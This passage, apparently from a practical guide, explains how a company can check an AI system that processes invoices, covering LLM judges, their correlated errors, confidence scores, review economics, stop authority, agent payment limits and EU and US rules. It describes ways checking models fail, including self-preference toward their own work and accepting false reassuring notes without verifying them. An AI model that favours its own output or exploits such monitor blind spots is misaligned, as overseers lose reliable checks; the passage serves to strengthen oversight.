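*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of this kind with the correction formula. The study used people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, gave each method only 10% of those choices, and had two OpenAI models judge the rest. The correction formula gave ranges 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which is hardly better than knowing nothing. The best of the other methods gave ranges of 27 to 30 points. Using the models' verdicts without correction was even worse, because in some cases the range never contained the true figure.

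The result of 6 in 56 therefore shows how well the correction formula works. A company that weights a random sample by the checking model's verdicts will rarely save much, but it shouldn't need several times as many human checks either.

The company gains more if the clerk is going to review all 610 flagged entries anyway, because it then has to estimate only the errors among the rest, as with entries that fail a rule. If a random sample of 400 accepted entries contains 3 errors, there are about 70 among all 9,390. Adding the 120 errors that the clerk finds in the flagged entries gives a total of about 190. The range for that total is roughly 145 to 325, compared with 100 to 390 for a plain random sample of 400.

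The company could also plant errors for the checking model, as it does for its human reviewers. It can plant hundreds in a copy of the month's entries, because no payment depends on the copy and boredom won't affect the model's checking. If the model catches 240 of 400 planted errors, the range for the month's total of real errors is only 185 to 217, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

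### Different models can make the same mistakes

One way to improve on a single checking model is to add two more and take a vote. This helps most if the models make different mistakes, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues (2025, a different Kim) and Goel and colleagues (2025) found correlated errors among models from different providers. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar errors.

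Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap among recent models. The models had to choose the better of two responses when the right choice was already known. A correlation of 0 means that two models' errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they are always wrong about the same cases. The researchers converted the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

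equivalent judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

On 400 pairs of responses, the results were:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent judges | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those 3 and 3 Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
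| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the second row come from different companies, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. A vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, barely above their individual average of 92%. Adding the small models made the group's errors much less alike but also added many less accurate votes, and the three strong models did better alone on these questions. On a separate set of safety questions, the mixed group did best.

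Suppose the invoice company adds a second checking model that is as good as the first, and the clerk reviews any entry that either one flags. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the second catches 48 of the 80 errors that the first missed. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.56, it catches only 21. The extra false alarms fall in the same proportion, from about 466 to 205, so the clerk spends about as long on each extra error caught. But 59 errors still get past both models, compared with 32, and their agreement is much weaker evidence that an entry is right.

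Changing the type of checker may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high effort. The cause isn't clear. The models may share training data, all the judges may apply the instructions too literally, or the human raters may have used unwritten conventions.

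Some evidence points the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. An overlap of 16% could still mean that the errors are correlated, though. If two judges were each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about 5% of the cases where at least one was. Still, the models clearly weren't interchangeable on those tasks, so the amount of overlap probably depends a good deal on the work.

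The company should also consider how much the checking model's errors overlap with those of the system it checks. If the same model does both jobs, it may misread an invoice the same way twice, and it may favour its own work. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* lists this self-preference among the known biases of AI judges, citing a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. Using a different provider's model should reduce self-preference, but the correlations suggest that many shared errors would remain. To measure the overlap, the company can test several candidate models on past errors from its log. It can then choose one that catches the errors its other checks miss.

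### Reassuring reports can mislead the checker

If the company gives the checking model extra notes, such as "the totals agree" or "the supplier record was verified", the model may accept a wrong note without checking it.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this with computer code. They asked language models whether pieces of code contained a security weakness, and supplied notes from a program that analyses code automatically. Some notes were false. These were either false assurances that a necessary safety check was present or false alarms that one was missing. The experiment used 916 pairs of weak and repaired code and eleven model configurations from four vendors.

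False assurances lowered the detection rate for real weaknesses by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. A warning that something is missing seems to prompt the model to look for it, while an assurance seems to make it less likely to check.

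When Liu and Gao told deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So the model was able to check the assurances, but mostly failed to do so without that instruction.

Liu and Gao tried several remedies. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% in the first test, but only from 38% to 45% on new code, which could be chance. Asking the model for its own verdict before showing it the notes did little to protect it from false assurances. The most successful method checked each claim in a separate request, then showed the model which claims the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when it was given false assurances. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which wasn't statistically significant.

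The experiment covered only code, but the invoice company can apply its finding with little effort. It can leave out of the checking model's prompt any assurance that the check doesn't require, including the first system's explanation of why its entry is right. If the check depends on whether the supplier record is current, a separate request or an ordinary rule check should establish that first.

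### Confidence scores and repeated answers

The AI system that produces the entries can also report its confidence in each one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* found that answers with higher stated confidence were usually more accurate, but the numbers were unreliable. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models were overconfident on average, by nearly 60 percentage points in the worst case. Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated of the models on MMLU-Pro, was still overconfident by about 10 points on MMMU-Pro. A company therefore can't assume that an entry marked "98% confident" has a 2% chance of error.

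A business can group outputs by confidence before drawing a random sample to check. One simulation used 200 human checks to estimate the accuracy of GPT-5.5's answers to the MMLU-Pro benchmark, 80.5% of which were correct. Taking the same number of answers from every confidence group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Sampling each group in proportion to its size reduced that error to 2.46 points.

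Most of that improvement came from avoiding equal sampling, which was a bad design because GPT-5.5's answers were concentrated in a few confidence groups and many of the checks went to groups with hardly any answers. A random sample of 200 that ignored confidence would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Using confidence properly reduced that to 2.46, about the same gain as adding 60 human checks.

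Scores are more useful for deciding which answers to review. Gulati and Wunder had three small open models judge their own answers to maths problems, and measured how many errors a person would find by reviewing the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. Using the models' yes-or-no scores, the reviewer would have found between 8% and 31% of the errors, depending on the model and the test, compared with 5% if the answers had been picked at random.

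The 8% was close to the maximum possible. In that case, 49% of the answers were wrong, so even a perfectly accurate score could have found only about 10% of the errors by reviewing 5% of the answers. In the case most like the invoice company's, 6% of the answers were wrong, and the score found 26% of the errors.

Gulati and Wunder also trained a small classifier on the numbers the model computed internally while judging. At the same 5% review rate, the classifier found 10% to 49% of the errors and beat the ordinary score every time. But when they trained it on one maths test and used it on the other, where some technical settings also differed, the ordinary score ranked answers better in five of six comparisons. Companies that use a model over the internet usually can't see these internal numbers.

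A confidence score can be accurate on average and still hide a predictable error. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, give the example of a system that is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time. If all its wrong answers confuse minutes with hours, a reviewer can't find them from the confidence scores but will find them immediately by checking the questions that involve time. Similarly, an invoice system could be 98% confident in every entry and right about 98% of them, while getting every credit note wrong.

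The company can also run the same invoice through the system several times and flag any entry that changes. Gulati and Wunder tested a similar method on 1,308 maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B had already answered once. They had the model solve each problem five more times and used the most common answer. This corrected 120 of the 229 original errors but replaced 28 right answers with wrong ones, raising accuracy from 82.5% to 89.5%.

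The other 109 errors, nearly half, remained after the vote. Some of those problems may have produced five different wrong answers, and that disagreement would at least have been a warning. But if the invoice system reads a credit note as an invoice every time, all five attempts will agree and the company will still pay the wrong amount.

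## Combining the checks and acting on what they find

No single check catches enough of the invoice company's errors, so the company needs several. Because each check takes staff time, it also has to decide which are worth running and in what order.

### What an error costs, and when it surfaces

The right check depends on how much harm an error would do, whether the company can undo it, and how soon someone would notice it without a check.

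| Error | Loss | Can the company undo it? | When does it surface? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clumsy sentence in an internal note | Almost none | Yes | When someone reads it | None beyond the reader |
| The cleaning bill charged to the warehouse | Small | Yes, by rebooking it | At an audit, if ever | A random sample, marked by someone who knows the buildings |
| A regular supplier overpaid by €400 | Moderate | Usually, by deducting it from the next payment | When someone reconciles the supplier's statement | Rules, and a monthly reconciliation |
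| €50,000 paid into a stranger's account | Large | Often not | When the real supplier asks for its money | A check on every entry before payment |

A fault costs more the longer it goes unnoticed, because the system keeps making the same mistake. If it spoils ten entries a week at €150 each, it costs about €300 if found the next day and €18,000 if found after twelve weeks.

### When a review is worth its cost

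Reviewing an output pays when:

error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of the review

Suppose 2% of entries are wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, and each error that gets through costs €150 on average. Reviewing one entry then saves an average of 2% × 60% × €150 = €1.80. If a review takes two and a half minutes and costs €1.50, it saves slightly more than it costs. Reviewing all 10,000 entries would cost €15,000 and save €18,000.

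The margin is small, so the company needs a precise estimate of its detection rate to decide whether the review is worthwhile. At a 50% detection rate, the review would only break even. Planting 50 errors gave an estimated range of 46% to 72%, so the review could be worth between €1.38 and €2.16. Planting 200 errors narrowed the range enough to justify the review.

Averages can also hide a better option, such as reviewing only the large invoices. Suppose the 1,000 invoices over €5,000 contain 50 of the 200 errors, at €450 each, and the other 9,000 contain 150 errors, at €50 each. The average error still costs €150, but reviewing a large invoice saves an average of €13.50, while reviewing any other saves €0.50. Reviewing only the large ones costs €1,500 and saves €13,500, so the company gains €12,000 instead of the €3,000 it would gain by reviewing every invoice.

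The formula is least reliable for rare and very large losses. If one entry in a million would send €1 million to a fraudster, catching 60% of such errors is worth only €0.60 per entry, so by the formula a review would cost more than it saves. But the company processes 120,000 entries a year, which gives it about a one in nine chance of such a loss each year. If losing €1 million would bankrupt the company, the average loss is the wrong basis for the decision. The company also could not measure such a low error rate by random sampling. It would do better to take a cheap precaution against that loss, such as phoning a supplier on a known number before paying into a new account.

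### From 200 errors to 62

The company first runs its cheapest check, a set of four rules, which catches 80 of the 200 wrong entries. The checking model then examines the entries that passed. It flags 72 (60%) of the 120 remaining wrong entries and about 485 (5%) of the correct ones. The clerk redoes all 557 flagged entries and confirms about 58 (80%) of the 72 real errors.

| Check | Wrong entries caught | Wrong entries left | Entries the clerk examines | Clerk's time |
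|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules | 80 | 120 | 178 | 15 hours |
| Checking model, then clerk | 58 | 62 | 557 | 46 hours |

Of the 62 errors that escape, the checking model accepted 48, and the clerk cleared the other 14 after the model had flagged them.

The company can test the prediction of 62 wrong entries a month by checking a random sample of released entries. In a sample of 400, it should expect two or three errors. If it finds seven, the range for the month is about 85 to 357 wrong entries, so the prediction was too optimistic. If it finds three, the range is about 26 to 218, which fits the prediction but also fits a much higher number. Combining a few months of samples gives a better test. With 8 errors in 1,200 entries, the range narrows to about 34 to 131 a month.

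The prediction is probably too optimistic, because the checking model's 60% came from a test on all 200 errors, and the rules have already removed many of the easy ones. Suppose 72 of the 120 errors the model caught in that test were among the 80 that the rules also catch. The model then caught only 48 of the 120 errors that the rules miss, or 40%. If the clerk still confirms 80% of those 48, 82 errors escape instead of 62. If the remaining errors are harder for her too and she confirms only half, 96 escape.

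Even a sample of 1,200 entries couldn't reliably distinguish 62 escaped errors from 82. The company should instead measure each check's detection rate on the kinds of errors that reach it. It can test the checking model on past errors that passed the rules, and test the clerk with planted errors that would pass the rules and look plausible to a typical reader.

The earlier checks also affect whether the clerk should read the remaining entries. Of the 9,265 entries that neither the rules nor the checking model flagged, about 0.5% are wrong. Reading one is worth roughly 0.5% × 60% × €150, or less than €0.50, so she should stop reading them. Large invoices may be an exception. If the earlier checks miss the same share of errors there, about 12 of the 1,000 are still wrong, and reviewing each invoice is worth €3.24 if the clerk catches 60% of errors. If she catches 30%, it is worth €1.62, barely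 more than it costs.

### Who may stop the system

The company should decide what it will do about a bad result before it has one.

| Finding | Immediate action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One released entry with the wrong bank details | Stop all automatic payments | Anyone who finds it |
| Five or more wrong entries in a weekly sample of 100 | Have a person approve every payment | The accounts supervisor |
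| Three errors of the same kind in a week | Hold all documents of that kind | The clerk |
| A clearly worse result on the fixed test | Return to the previous version, if possible | The system's owner |

The limit of five errors applies to the entries as the AI system proposed them. If the error rate is still 2%, a weekly sample will reach that limit by chance in about 5% of weeks. If the rate has doubled to 4%, the sample will reach it in 37% of weeks.

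Anyone should be able to stop payments, but only the supervisor or her deputy should be able to restart them. An unnecessary stop does little harm here, because a one-day stop delays about 450 payments, most of which aren't due for weeks. Stopping a customer chatbot is more disruptive, so a business that runs one needs a substitute ready, such as a page with the official policy and a phone number.

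### One wrong account number, from discovery to restart

Suppose the supervisor finds the wrong bank account in a sampled entry. The invoice lists one account for payments in euros and another for dollars, and the AI system chose the dollar account. Both accounts are in the supplier register, so no rule flagged the entry.

She first stops automatic payments to contain the problem. The waiting entries stay unpaid until someone has compared their account numbers with the invoices. She leaves the original entries in the log unchanged.

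The company then searches the log for past cases and finds 150 invoices with two account numbers. It re-checks the entries and finds that 12 are wrong. It has already paid 9 of those invoices, so it contacts all 9 suppliers, including those that haven't complained, and tells them what happened.

To find the cause, someone runs the 12 invoices through the previous version of the prompt, several times each. If the errors disappear, the new wording probably caused them. If they recur, the problem probably predates the new wording, and the look-back has to cover an earlier period too.

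Before anyone rewrites the prompt, the supervisor sets aside 50 of the 150 invoices. The developer uses the other 100 to revise the prompt, and the supervisor tests the new version on the 50. Even if all 50 come out right, the error rate on such invoices could still be as high as about 6%. She therefore restarts payments with a new rule that sends every invoice with two account numbers to the clerk. She also adds several of these invoices to the fixed test to help catch the fault if a later update brings it back.

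### When an AI agent acts at once

An AI agent is a system that takes actions itself, such as sending an email or making a payment. The invoice system only proposes entries, so the company can catch an error before any money moves. If an agent paid each invoice as it arrived and the checks ran overnight, the checks would still catch the same 138 errors, but only after all 200 wrong payments had gone out. The company would then have to try to recover the money.

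Checks on an agent therefore have to come before any action that is hard to undo. The simplest way to ensure this is to add a delay. The agent can prepare payments all day, the rules and the checking model can examine them in the afternoon, and the payment software can send the approved ones in the evening, a delay that few suppliers will notice.

Some agents need to be checked as they work rather than at the end of the day, because each action depends on the last. If an agent takes 20 actions to complete a task and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of tasks will include a wrong action. Later actions may build on the mistake. A check at the end can find it, but by then the agent may have emailed a customer or deleted a file.

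Asking a person to approve every action would recreate the clerk's original problem, with even more to approve. A better arrangement sorts actions by whether the company can reverse them:

| Action | Check |
|---|---|
| Reading an invoice or drafting an email | None before the action; sample it later |
| Changing a record that the company can restore | Rules before the action; sample it later |
| Paying a known account, up to €5,000 | Rules and a checking model before the action |
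| Paying more, paying a new account or deleting records for good | A person's approval before the action |

The payment software should enforce these limits. An instruction in the agent's prompt isn't enough, because the agent can fail to follow it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed and supplies it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses one in its work. Most of the Act's checking duties apply only to high-risk systems. One group of high-risk systems covers uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The other covers certain regulated products and their safety components.

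Processing invoices isn't in either group, so the invoice company's system probably isn't high-risk. A system that screens job applicants probably is high-risk. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change that, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, which summarises the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft also treats several linked systems or agents as one system if they together serve a high-risk purpose, so a business can't avoid the rules by splitting a task among them.

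*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight areas, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation also softened a duty that covers ordinary systems too. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, rather than ensure that their staff know enough.

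The postponement did not change the main articles on checking. In the text published by the European Commission, *Article 12* covers logs, *Article 14* covers human oversight, and *Article 26* covers deployers.

| Subject | Required for high-risk systems | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The system can record events automatically, and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Which fields to record, in most cases |
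| Human oversight | Reviewers can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it; deployers give them training, authority and support | How many outputs they check, and what share of errors they must catch |
| Automation bias | The provider enables reviewers to remain aware of it | How to reduce it |
| Monitoring | Deployers follow the provider's instructions, suspend use and notify the authorities if they have reason to suspect certain risks, and report serious incidents immediately | How to sample, and what error rate is too high |

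The rules are more specific for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control. This resembles the double-checks in hospitals. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's decision.

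Six months of logs won't be enough for errors that surface as slowly as those in the Australian welfare system. Most errors also fall well short of a "serious incident". The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. A deployer that waited for one of these before acting would ignore most of the errors found in its weekly sample.

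The AI Act's duty on automation bias is weaker than it looks. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it falls on the provider, although the deployer controls some of the causes, such as how the work is organised. They also expect it to be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer deferred too much requires knowing the right decision, and for many decisions nobody does. Making reviewers aware of the bias may not help much either, since general warnings have had mixed results in experiments. Where right answers exist, a deployer can plant errors to measure how often reviewers miss them, but the Act doesn't require this.

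### What American bank supervisors expect

Banks were checking statistical models, such as those that predict loan defaults, long before they used language models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other American regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Much of it would suit the invoice company. It describes comparing a model's outputs with what happened, setting thresholds for acceptable performance, and monitoring models bought from suppliers as well as those the bank built. It also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective, and the standing to get something changed. A clerk who can spot a wrong entry but can't reject it without her manager's permission doesn't meet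 that standard.

But the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A bank that uses a language model to read invoices has to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators plan to ask for information about generative AI and agents, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

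Neither the Act nor the guidance gives an error rate, a sample size or a detection rate to aim for, so the invoice company has to choose these itself.

### The six questions answered

The clerk spends about 61 hours a month on flagged entries and up to 42 more on large invoices that neither check flagged. The supervisor spends about 33 hours on the random sample. Someone else plants 50 errors a month in the clerk's queue.

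| Question | Before payment | After payment |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | The rules and the checking model, then the clerk or her deputy | The accounts supervisor or her deputy |
| Which outputs? | Software checks all 10,000 entries; the clerk redoes about 735 flagged ones and reads the other invoices over €5,000 | 100 entries a week, picked by chance from the complete list |
| Against what reference? | The original invoice, the supplier register and the accounting rules | All ten fields, worked out from the invoice and the accounting rules before seeing the entry |
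| How often? | Every day, before the evening payment run | Every Monday |
| What result triggers action? | Any flag holds the payment; three errors of the same kind in a week hold all such documents | Any wrong bank details stop automatic payments; five or more wrong entries mean that a person approves every payment |
| What goes on record? | Every flag, decision and edit, with the model version and the reviewer's name | Every entry checked, right or wrong, as the system proposed it and as the company released it |
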